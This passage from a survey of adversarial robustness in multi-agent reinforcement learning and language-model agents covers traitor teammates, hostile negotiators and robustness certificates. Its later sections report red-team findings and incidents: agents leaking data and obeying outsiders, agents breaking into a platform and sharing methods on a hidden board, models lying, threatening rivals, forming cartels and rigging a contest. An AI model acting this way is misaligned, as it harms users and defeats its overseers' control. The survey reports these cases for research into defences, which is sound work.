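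According to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which describes the benchmark, a team earns reward for damage and kills as well as for winning, up to a total of about 20. A team can therefore lose and still score well, so a reward of 9.39 doesn't mean that the team was still half as good.

The random Stalker is the more important comparison, because the team already lost nearly every battle with it. A team with one useless member is in effect fighting four against five. The trained Stalker mostly hid until its team was nearly beaten, then walked towards the enemy and usually died. Occasionally it lured teammates away. Lin and colleagues report no battles without the Stalker, so most of the collapse may come from losing a fighter rather than from the Stalker working against its team.

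Later work confirmed that such teams are fragile. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested two standard algorithms whose teams won every battle when no adversary interfered, and neither was robust to attacks on actions. On the same map, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) altered one Stalker's observations and reduced the team's reward more than an earlier attack designed for teams did.

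### Misleading the other agents

A traitor can do more harm if its behavior makes its teammates act badly too. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, trained one to do this. A common measure of influence between agents is the mutual information between the traitor's action $a^\alpha$ and teammate $i$'s next action $a^i$:

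$$I(a^\alpha; a^i) = H(a^i) - H(a^i \mid a^\alpha)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty, given the current state and the teammates' current actions. The traitor can increase this quantity by making its teammates less predictable. But it can also do so by adapting its own actions until they predict what its teammates were going to do anyway, which influences nobody. The teammates' policies are fixed, so the second way is easier to learn. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore drop the second term.

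They also give the traitor a target. During training, a separate network learns which action by each teammate would hurt the team most. The traitor then receives the reward

$$r_t^\alpha + \lambda\sum_i I_{i,t}$$

where $r_t^\alpha$ is its reward for the team's failure, $I_{i,t}$ measures how closely teammate $i$'s predicted next action matches the target, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this bonus. The attacker doesn't need access to the teammates' networks.

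The attack scored higher than competing attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle of 10 marines against 11, the traitor's teammates arrived in two groups, and the first group died before the second could help. The teammates also spread their fire over many enemies instead of killing them one at a time.

Li, Guo and colleagues then tested the attack on ten small physical robots that were supposed to gather in one place. In photographs of the final positions, one robot had joined the traitor while the others gathered elsewhere. Under the rival attacks, the traitor drove off alone and the rest gathered normally. This is good evidence that traitors can mislead real robots, but the traitor misled only one of the other nine. The paper reports the traitor's score, which in this test was the distance between the robots. Because that distance also rises when the traitor drives away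 alone, it's hard to tell how much worse the other robots did at their task.

### Do good teams make robust teams?

Most of these experiments used one or two algorithms and a single game. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison across 18 tasks involving robot hands, swarms of quadrotors, traffic lights and voltage control in power grids. They changed one training setting at a time from the defaults of three common algorithms, which gave 34 variants. They trained each variant on every task with five random seeds, for a total of 3,060 teams.

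Each team went through 27 tests, for a total of 82,620 experiments. One test was under normal conditions. The other 26 covered 13 kinds of disturbance, with two tests for each. Six kinds affected observations, six affected actions, and one changed the environment, such as an object's mass. The robustness test measured average reward while the disturbance continued. The resilience test started from the state the disturbance had left the team in and measured how well the team recovered.

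Teams that did well under normal conditions also tended to do well under mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. Robustness to wrong actions didn't predict robustness to wrong observations, and coping with small errors in every agent didn't predict coping with a large error in one. A developer who tests only one kind of disturbance therefore learns little about the others.

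Training settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Sharing one network among all agents, a popular setting, often reduced both normal performance and robustness. Choosing the best settings for each task improved normal performance by an average of 53 percent, robustness by 35 percent and resilience by 60 percent. These figures probably overstate the gains, because Li, Mao and colleagues chose the settings by their results on the same three measures. More convincingly, the chosen settings also improved the robustness of a separate defence method by 66 percent.

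The study can't show how badly a team performs when one member is fully adversarial. When it disturbed one agent's actions, it gave the harmful policy a weight of only 20 percent and the agent's own policy the other 80. It also measured robustness as an average over disturbances, not as the worst case.

### Working out which teammate to trust

Engineers use the term Byzantine failure for a component that keeps running but may behave in any way, including maliciously. The other components aren't told which one has failed. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a game with hidden types. Before each episode, each agent is randomly assigned a type, honest or corrupted, and the attacker chooses all the actions of a corrupted agent. The paper studies games with at most one corrupted agent.

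A team could choose one policy that does well on average over all the possible assignments. Such a policy has to compromise between trusting everyone and trusting nobody. Li, Guo and colleagues instead let each agent update its belief from what it has seen so far, its history $h$, and solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid h)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(\pi,\hat\pi)\right]$$

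where $\theta$ lists the agents' types, $\hat\pi$ is the attacker's policy and $V_\theta$ is the team's expected reward. Each agent plays its best response to its current belief, assuming that a corrupted teammate does as much harm as it can.

Take a team of four agents, A, B, C and D. In training, Li, Guo and colleagues keep every agent honest half the time and otherwise corrupt one at random, so each has a 12.5 percent chance of being corrupted. If A knows that it is honest, the remaining possibilities are that everyone is honest or that B, C or D is corrupted. Their probabilities are in the ratio 4:1:1:1, so A starts with a 4/7 belief that everyone is honest and a 1/7 belief that B is corrupted.

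B now retreats from a fight. Suppose an honest agent would do this 10 percent of the time and a corrupted one 60 percent. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting weight by the probability of what A saw:

| Possibility | Starting weight | After one retreat | After two retreats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 4 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 (33%) | 0.04 (10%) |
| B corrupted | 1 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 (50%) | 0.36 (86%) |
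| C corrupted | 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 (8%) | 0.01 (2%) |
| D corrupted | 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 (8%) | 0.01 (2%) |

Suppose a plan that relies on B earns 20 if B is honest and 5 if B is corrupted, while a plan without B always earns 14. If $p$ is the probability that B is corrupted, relying on B earns $20 - 15p$ on average, which is more than 14 only when $p$ is below 0.4. A should therefore rely on B at first and stop after a single retreat. An agent that never updated its belief would keep relying on B.

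A deployed agent can't do this calculation exactly, because it has no access to its teammates' action probabilities. Li, Guo and colleagues train a network with memory to estimate the types from each agent's observations. The true types are available only during training.

Li, Guo and colleagues then froze the team and trained a new attacker against each agent in turn. In a two-player matrix game, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft battle, the team came close to the highest reward possible under attack and did about as well as a team that was told who the traitor was. However, the StarCraft team had four marines against three enemies, so it could lose one and still fight on equal terms. In the food-gathering game, the researchers switched off collisions, so the traitor could not block its teammates.

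In theory, the method also guarantees that the belief converges to the truth as time goes to infinity, and that the policy then does at least as well as one that never updates. But a traitor can behave exactly like an honest teammate until the decisive moment, giving the others no evidence, and the episode might be over by the time they notice.

It's also unclear how well the defence transfers to other attacks. Li, Guo and colleagues report that it holds up against false observations, and argue that these do harm only through the actions they cause. Li, Mao and colleagues, however, cite the same method as a defence against corrupted actions that remains vulnerable to false observations.

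### The adversary that only sabotages

Another defence would be to train the team against a harmful partner, as in the previous section. Lauffer and colleagues explain why this often fails in cooperative tasks. In a small game of the kind they use, the victim chooses a row, its partner chooses a column, and both receive the number shown.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

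An adversary trained to minimise the victim's reward always plays E. Every victim policy then earns −1, so the victim has nothing to learn. No sensible partner would play E, since C and D are better for both players whatever the victim does. Lauffer and colleagues call such behavior self-sabotage.

They add the condition that the adversary must be a best response to some possible partner. In symbols, the adversary $\pi_a$ solves

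$$\min_{\pi_a} U(\pi_v,\pi_a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_a \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'$$

where $\pi_v$ is the victim, $U$ is the victim's reward and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. This rules out E. If the victim always plays A, the adversary plays D, which would be the right choice with a partner who plays B. The victim can learn from this. It ends up playing A and B half the time each, which earns 0.5 on average against any partner who meets the condition. In a zero-sum game the condition changes nothing, because hurting the victim is already the adversary's best response.

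Rational Policy Gradient, Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, enforces the condition by giving the adversary a private training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns to cooperate with the manipulator, and the manipulator learns to behave in ways that make the adversary bad for the victim. If $\theta$ and $\mu$ are the parameters of the adversary and the manipulator, one round of training is

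$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\mu), \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \beta\,\nabla_\mu U(\pi_v,\theta')$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the step sizes. The first step makes the adversary a better partner for the manipulator. The second looks ahead to the updated adversary and changes the manipulator so that this adversary would do worse with the victim. The adversary also gets a little practice with the victim itself, so that it doesn't fail merely because the victim is unfamiliar. After training, the manipulator is no longer needed.

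In one Overcooked kitchen, this attack found a partner that circles counterclockwise, the opposite direction from the victim. The victim scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with this partner. A person who went counterclockwise might cause the same failure, so a developer would want to fix it.

Lauffer and colleagues also trained policies to withstand such partners and tested them in a game where two players who cannot see each other's position collect red or green coins. The players earn 1 if they meet and show the same colour. The table gives the victim's average reward. One rational attack minimised this reward, and the other maximised regret, the gap between what the victim earned with the adversary and what another player could earn with the same adversary.

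| Victim's training | Reward in training | Saboteur | Rational attack on reward | Rational attack on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a saboteur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary that maximised regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Training against a saboteur produced a useless policy, while both kinds of rational training gave good protection. The attack on regret cut self-play's reward to 0.16, although self-play looks like the most robust method if judged only by the attack on reward. Even the attack on regret may miss the worst rational partner, since the policy in the third row earned 0.65 with its own training adversary, less than under either attack.

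The condition also doesn't strictly rule out sabotage in the coin game. If a partner never collects any coins, the reward is zero whatever the other player does, so every policy is a best response to that partner, including one that collects no coins. The algorithm probably avoids sabotage because a manipulator that never collected coins would give the adversary no reward to learn from, and because the adversary also practises with the victim. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee convergence to rational strategies.

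An adversarial teammate may also be selfish rather than simply a saboteur. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), agents learned to cooperate in a group where some members might take more than their share. Training against a defector that kept learning made the group more robust than training against a fixed one. A lone defector was the worst case, because several defectors had less cooperation to exploit.

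### What can a team still guarantee?

None of these defences can stop a teammate with full control of its actions from ruining some tasks. Every policy in the last table scores zero against the saboteur, and training can't fix this because the task needs two players. Restricting the adversary to rational behavior helps against unfamiliar or careless partners, but a hijacked robot isn't bound by that restriction.

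Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, therefore set a more modest goal. In their model, a central planner chooses an action for every agent, and an attacker can replace the actions of a fixed, unknown group of agents. Teammates can discard a suspicious message, and some defences against false messages come with certificates, but nobody can undo an action already taken. The planner can at best maximise $W(\pi)$, the expected reward of its policy $\pi$ against the most damaging replacements. The highest $W(\pi)$ that any policy can reach, $v^*$, corresponds to the value of a zero-sum game.

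A deterministic policy can achieve $v^*$ if the attacker sees the plan before acting. Otherwise, the team may need to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

$v^*$ depends mostly on the task. If two robots carry a glass panel and either can drop it, $v^*$ is the lowest possible reward, and even a terrible policy achieves it. With four marines against three enemies, $v^*$ is close to the maximum. Spare agents may therefore protect a team more than any training method can. A fair test of a defence would compare the team's reward under attack with $v^*$, or at least with its reward when the corrupted agent is missing. The second comparison would also show how much of the harm comes from being misled and how much from being a member short.

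A team can't reliably learn $v^*$ by watching attacks. Let $m_k$ be the team's expected reward in episode $k$ against what the attacker actually does. Over $K$ episodes, the shortfall in guaranteed reward splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(v^* - W(\pi_k)\bigr) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(v^* - m_k) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(m_k - W(\pi_k)\bigr)$$

The first sum compares the best guarantee with the reward under the actual attacks, and Sun and Wang's learning method limits its growth to roughly $\sqrt{K}$. The second sum measures how much worse the attacker could have done. The team can't observe it, because a restrained attacker never reveals what else it could do. Sun and Wang construct two situations that produce identical observations but call for different policies. In at least one of them, any learner's total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even though the first sum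 is zero.

A team that has survived every attack so far may therefore only have met attackers who were holding back. To learn how vulnerable the team is, its developers have to attack it themselves, or work out in advance which agents an attacker could take over and what those agents could do. Sun and Wang's examples of takeover include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a language-model agent reads.

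## How do language-model agents fare against hostile agents?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide what to do and then does it by sending messages, making offers or running code. As people use these agents for more buying, negotiating and programming, the agents will increasingly encounter agents acting for other people or organizations.

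Like a frozen Go program, a language model has fixed weights between updates. Many customers run copies of the same model, so an opponent can study one copy and use what it learns against the rest. Copies also tend to behave alike. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their branch of the code the same name. But a language-model agent is less predictable than a frozen Go program because its behavior also depends on the text it reads, including whatever its opponent writes.

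Most of the mathematics doesn't carry over to language-model agents. A Go player has at most 362 moves to choose from, whereas an agent with an email account can write anything to anyone. There is also usually no agreed payoff, such as a way to weigh a leaked password against missed meetings, and without one the game's value and an agent's exploitability are undefined. Although price negotiation has a payoff in money, *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it has no automatic check of whether an agent bargained well, like the test suites used for code. Researchers therefore either measure how much worse an agent does when someone is hostile, or use a game small enough to solve.

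### A game with a known solution

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) took the second approach. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom while the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Each cell shows Row's prize first, then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $k$, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set $k$ to 2, 4 or 8. Raising $k$ makes Top more tempting, but in equilibrium Row still plays Top exactly half the time, because Row's mixture has to leave Column indifferent between Left and Right, and Column's prizes don't depend on $k$. Column should play Left with probability $1/k$.

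Six models played both roles, each time in a fresh conversation. When they could reason before answering and $k$ was 8, all six played Top in at least 95 percent of their games as Row, much like human subjects in an earlier study. If Row always plays Top, Column can always play Right and earn 2 per game instead of the equilibrium 1.5. Row then earns 1 instead of 1.875.

Foster read a sample of the models' replies. In many of them, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly but then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

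A tool that supplied random numbers helped, but only when a model chose to use it. Gemma 4 used it in 98 percent of decisions when $k$ was 2 and in 7 percent when $k$ was higher. To measure how much an opponent could gain, Foster split each model's answers in half, found the best response to one half and scored that response against the other. With the tool available, an opponent playing this way still earned about 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff against Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

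*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) similarly found that two language models rarely used the strongest move in a card game, although their instructions stated the rule for it word for word. They used it in 0.6 and 3.7 percent of their attacks, compared with 31.9 percent for the agents trained by self-play that beat them.

### Relying on a liar

Anthropic tested whether agents notice that a source is lying to them. In each episode, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on reports from four scouts that each describe part of it. Three scouts are honest, and the fourth lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. The scouts' reports partly overlap, so a false report eventually contradicts an honest one. Nobody tells the listener that a source might be unreliable.

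Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averages all the reports, and the other drops the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted the liar. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the weakest models, from the Sonnet family, fell to 0.62, while the best model, Mythos 5, stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between averaging all the reports and identifying the liar perfectly.

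An agent that trusted nobody would avoid being fooled, but it would fail another of Anthropic's tests, in which groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each of the deciding facts was known to only one agent. To choose correctly, agents had to share what they alone knew and believe what the others told them. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Making agents more suspicious of everyone would probably lower the groups' scores further.

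In Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, the liar is a teammate. Three agents running the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B answer exam questions together, and one of them deliberately gives wrong answers. The damage depended on how the team communicated:

| Method | Drop in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Agent Q-Mix (agents learn when to consult whom) | 2.86 |
| LLM-Debate | 8.57 |
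| GPTSwarm | 10.00 |
| AutoGen | 10.00 |

The test had only 70 questions. The best method lost two and the worst lost seven, and a difference of five questions is weak evidence that one method is more robust than another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that their agents learned to cut off the unreliable member, which would explain the result, but the accuracy figures can't confirm it.

Hostile members can also do harm by preventing a decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups with a controlled share of hostile agents had to settle on a number that an honest member had proposed. Most failures came from never reaching agreement rather than from agreeing on an invalid number.

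### Hostile negotiators

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had language models haggle over 128 real products. The buyer has a secret budget $B$, the seller has a secret cost $C$, and if they agree on a price $P$ the buyer scores

$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

A buyer scored 1 for getting the product at cost, 0 for paying the whole budget or walking away, and −1 for offering more than the budget. The seller was another language model, given either neutral instructions or instructions to beg, insult the buyer, or refuse nearly every offer.

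| Buyer | Neutral | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to bargain | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Liu and colleagues describe the general-purpose models as prone to "artificial empathy" towards the begging seller, but GPT-5.4 scored only 0.02 lower against that seller than against the neutral one. Its score fell by about two thirds against the insulting seller, though it's hard to tell whether the insults intimidated the buyer or whether a seller with these instructions concedes less. The unyielding seller is also a poor test of the buyer, because when a seller refuses nearly everything, walking away with 0 is close to the best anyone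 can do. Only negative scores are clear failures there. A seller like this also hurts its own business, much like the self-sabotaging partners in the previous section.

An opponent may be able to exploit a negotiating agent just by making an extreme opening offer. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents modelled the other side's preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals as a result, and that opening offers largely determined the final agreement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models and found that the company that made a model was a more reliable predictor of who gained than the model's capability rank.

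### Spotting a saboteur and still failing to agree

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents that negotiate with each other repeatedly can learn whom to trust, as people do. Five parties negotiate a project with five open issues, and a deal needs four votes. One party secretly wants the talks to fail but has to keep up a plausible public position. The four honest parties could always find a deal that suits them all and pass it without the saboteur's vote.

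The same parties played 20 games in a row. After each game, every agent scored how much it trusted each of the others, and it carried only these scores into the next game. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, with two or three easygoing honest parties and the rest hard bargainers. In the setting with two hard bargainers, the agents ranked the saboteur as the least trustworthy party in 82.5 to 100 percent of their assessments by the fifth game.

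In experiments by Sarker and colleagues, agents without trust scores reached a deal in 36.5 to 47 percent of games, and giving them the scores produced no significant improvement. When the agents were also told how to use the scores in proposing and voting, Grok's agreement rate rose by 9 to 23 percentage points. The same advice with random scores had no significant effect, so the information in the scores mattered as well as the advice. Gemini assessed the other agents more accurately than Grok did, but its agreement rate improved less.

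The honest hard bargainers also contributed to the failures. Without trust scores, they voted down 67 to 81 percent of the offers that met their minimum requirements. They often held out for more, and some treated the saboteur's expected "no" as proof that a deal was lost, even though four votes were enough. Two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, reached a deal in about 95 percent of games with a saboteur, though GPT-5.4 Mini did so partly by accepting deals below its own minimum. One saboteur among five voters therefore does great damage only when the group already struggles to agree.

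### Scripted and optimised adversaries

The lying scout, the wrong-answering teammate, the three difficult sellers and the saboteur are all scripted adversaries, which follow a rule or prompt their designers wrote. An optimised adversary instead comes from a search for the behavior that would hurt a particular victim most. Scripted opponents can therefore make a victim look much safer than it is, as the randomly moving opponents did with the simulated runner.

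The scripted attacks could be stronger. The scout that lies at a fixed rate could instead tell the truth until a high-stakes decision came up, or lie only about things no other scout reports. The saboteur could vote for a few harmless deals to build trust. Even changing the model behind the saboteur affected how often agents singled it out, from 97 to 99 percent of assessments for a Gemini saboteur to 89 to 96 percent for a Grok saboteur.

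TERMS-Bench tests 13 models against simulated negotiators, one of them adversarial. Because each negotiator's behavior is fully specified, Zhang and colleagues can calculate the best possible way to negotiate with it and see how far an agent falls short. This measures how well the agent exploits the negotiator. To measure how exploitable the agent itself is, they would have to hold the agent fixed and optimize the negotiator against it.

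Foster's opponent does this for a one-shot game with two actions. For full conversations, the closest equivalent is the trained buyer in the last row of the negotiation table. Liu and colleagues present it as a better negotiator, but they built it the same way as the robot adversaries, by reinforcement learning against an opponent that didn't learn. The seller was a copy of the same model, Qwen3-30B, without this training. At first the buyer learned to make offers so low that the seller walked away. Later it learned to keep the seller talking, and closed about 92 percent of deals in the final test. Its share of the money at stake in completed deals rose from 24 to 84 percent.

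This attack also worked on a stronger seller that the buyer had never met. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer scored 0.41, while GPT-5.4 itself scored 0.18 as the buyer. An attacker could probably do more to the original seller than the experiment shows. Liu and colleagues intercepted any reply in which the seller broke its cost limit, so that the buyer couldn't learn to exploit such errors, but a real attacker would have no reason to avoid exploiting them.

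In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) trained both the hostile agents and their targets. In a simplified New York, 150 navigators try to reach their destinations while 100 persuaders try to talk them into routes past advertising billboards. Navigators don't know which agents are persuaders. All the agents started as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model, and went through ten rounds of training. The navigators' success rate rose from 46.0 percent to a peak of 57.3 percent in the last round. The share that passed a billboard was lowest in round eight, at 70.7 percent, so the navigators weren't safest when they were most successful.

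The navigators refused more than 90 percent of bad suggestions on the spot, but they were vulnerable to repeated attempts. In 1,500 episodes that Sinha and colleagues examined afterwards, 84.6 percent of the navigators that turned down a first bad suggestion were still counted as manipulated by the end. Of those that met a persuader once, 56.6 percent passed a billboard, compared with 94.8 percent of those that met persuaders several times. Some of this difference may have nothing to do with persuasion, because the measure counts every navigator that passes a billboard, for whatever reason, and a lost navigator has more time both to meet persuaders and to wander past billboards. The persuaders were adapting to navigators that changed every round, so they may have been well short of a best response to the final navigators.

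The same caution applies to defences: some that stopped every attack in a fixed test set have failed against attacks adapted to them.

### Hostility from conflicting instructions

Agents can become adversaries without anyone intending it. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software in a new programming language, but assigned each copy a different language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. They had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

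All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic distinguishes four ways the conflict could end: everyone accepts a truce, one agent locks the others out by force, all but one give up, or nothing is settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. The truce figure overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved, because in some of those runs an agent first won by force and then backed down.

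Each agent here faced a copy of itself that had a legitimate job to do. A truce is possible when both sides would rather stop, but an attacker might offer one as a trick. Some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by proposing a speed contest between the programming languages. In one case, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then gave up what their users had asked for. The dispute ended peacefully, but a hostile agent could presumably propose a rigged contest too.

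### Agents among people and other agents

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty AI researchers probe six agents for weaknesses over two weeks. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents.

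In one case, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and later pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. Under further pressure, it asked twice for confirmation, then reset its whole email setup and lost access to its mail.

Most of the attackers were people, who could watch what an agent did and try something else. This makes the study closer to an optimised attack than most of the laboratory experiments. It shows that such failures happen, but Shapira and colleagues didn't intend to estimate how often. They also gave untrusted people direct access to the agents, which the security advice for OpenClaw, the software they used, warns against. An owner who followed that advice would presumably be harder to attack.

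Bad behavior can also spread between agents without an outside attacker. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) describes how OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in 2026. The agents shared methods on a hidden message board, and at least one reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing so. It is unclear how much the agents influenced each other, because an agent probably found the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

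Training agents to resist hostile ones may have had side effects. Anthropic added such training to some Claude models, along with training for running a business. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market where agents compete, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. According to Anderson, this stopped when Anthropic left both kinds of training out of Claude Opus 4.8. It isn't clear which kind caused the dishonesty. But *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that the new model handled prompt injection and adversarial situations somewhat worse, and calls the missing training the likely reason. The dishonesty came back with the next major model, Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it set a record in a vending simulation while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces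 and ignoring refunds.

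## What does a robustness certificate for a policy prove?

In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) hope to end the contest between attackers and defenders with certificates, which hold for every attack in a stated set. Researchers call three different results "certified" or "provable", and these differ in what "every" refers to.

An action certificate concerns a single state $s$. It proves that

$$\pi(s+\delta)=\pi(s)\quad\text{for every error } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

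so no observation error of size $\varepsilon$ or less changes what the agent does there. The action may have been a bad one to begin with, and the proof doesn't extend to any other state.

A reward certificate concerns a whole episode. For every sequence of errors $\delta_1,\delta_2,\dots$ within the attacker's budget, it proves that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\ge \underline{R}$$

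Individual actions may change as long as the expected total stays above $\underline{R}$. Because the expected total is an average, a single episode can still end below $\underline{R}$.

A training guarantee concerns the method that produces the policy. If $\pi_1^t$ is the victim's policy after round $t$ of training, it proves that after enough rounds $T$

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{\pi_2}J(\pi_1^t,\pi_2)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}J(\pi_1,\pi_2)-\kappa$$

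for any chosen tolerance $\kappa$. Here "every" refers to opponents' policies instead of observation errors. On average over training, the victim's worst-case payoff is within $\kappa$ of the best that any policy could secure.

### Interval bounds

One way to certify an action is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a tiny network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that computes

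$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$$

and then rates two actions as $Q_A=2h_1+h_2$ and $Q_B=h_2$. The agent takes the action with the higher rating. Suppose it observes $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0.5$, and an attacker can change each number by up to 0.1 or 0.2.

| Quantity | No error | Errors up to 0.1 | Errors up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
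| $h_1$ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $Q_A$ | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| $Q_B$ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

With errors up to 0.1, A's rating is at least 0.9 and B's is at most 0.7, so the agent must choose A. With errors up to 0.2, the ranges overlap and the method can't certify the choice. The attacker still can't change the action, though, because $Q_A-Q_B=2h_1$, which is at least 0.2. The ranges are too wide because the calculation lets $h_2$ be low in one rating and high in the other at the same time. As a result, it certifies A only for errors below 0.125, half the true limit of 0.25. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer.

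Lütjens, Everett and How used a refined version of this idea in 2020. According to Li and colleagues, the agent computes a guaranteed minimum rating for each action at every step and takes the action with the highest minimum. Kumar, Levine and Feizi object in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this minimum bounds only the network's own estimate of future reward. If the estimate is wrong, the agent may earn much less than the bound.

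A cruder calculation bounds how fast the whole network's output can change with its input. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, use it to limit how much value a policy can lose to the worst observation attack of size $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\alpha\,c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

$\tilde L$ is a product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices, $c$ depends on the type of policy, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, but the total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if $c\tilde L\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and give a tighter one that depends on which states the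 policy visits.

Their main theorem is that pruning, which sets some of the network's weights to zero, never raises this bound. They also make the stronger claim that pruning never makes the policy less robust, which doesn't follow. Suppose a network copies its input $x$ twice and subtracts one copy from the other. Its output is always zero, so no attack can affect it. If we prune one of the two final weights, the output becomes $x$ and the attacker controls it completely, yet $\tilde L$ falls from 2 to about 1.4. Pedley and colleagues also attacked pruned policies for simulated robots and found that moderate pruning helped, but this finding comes from particular attacks and doesn't follow from the theorem.

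### Randomised smoothing

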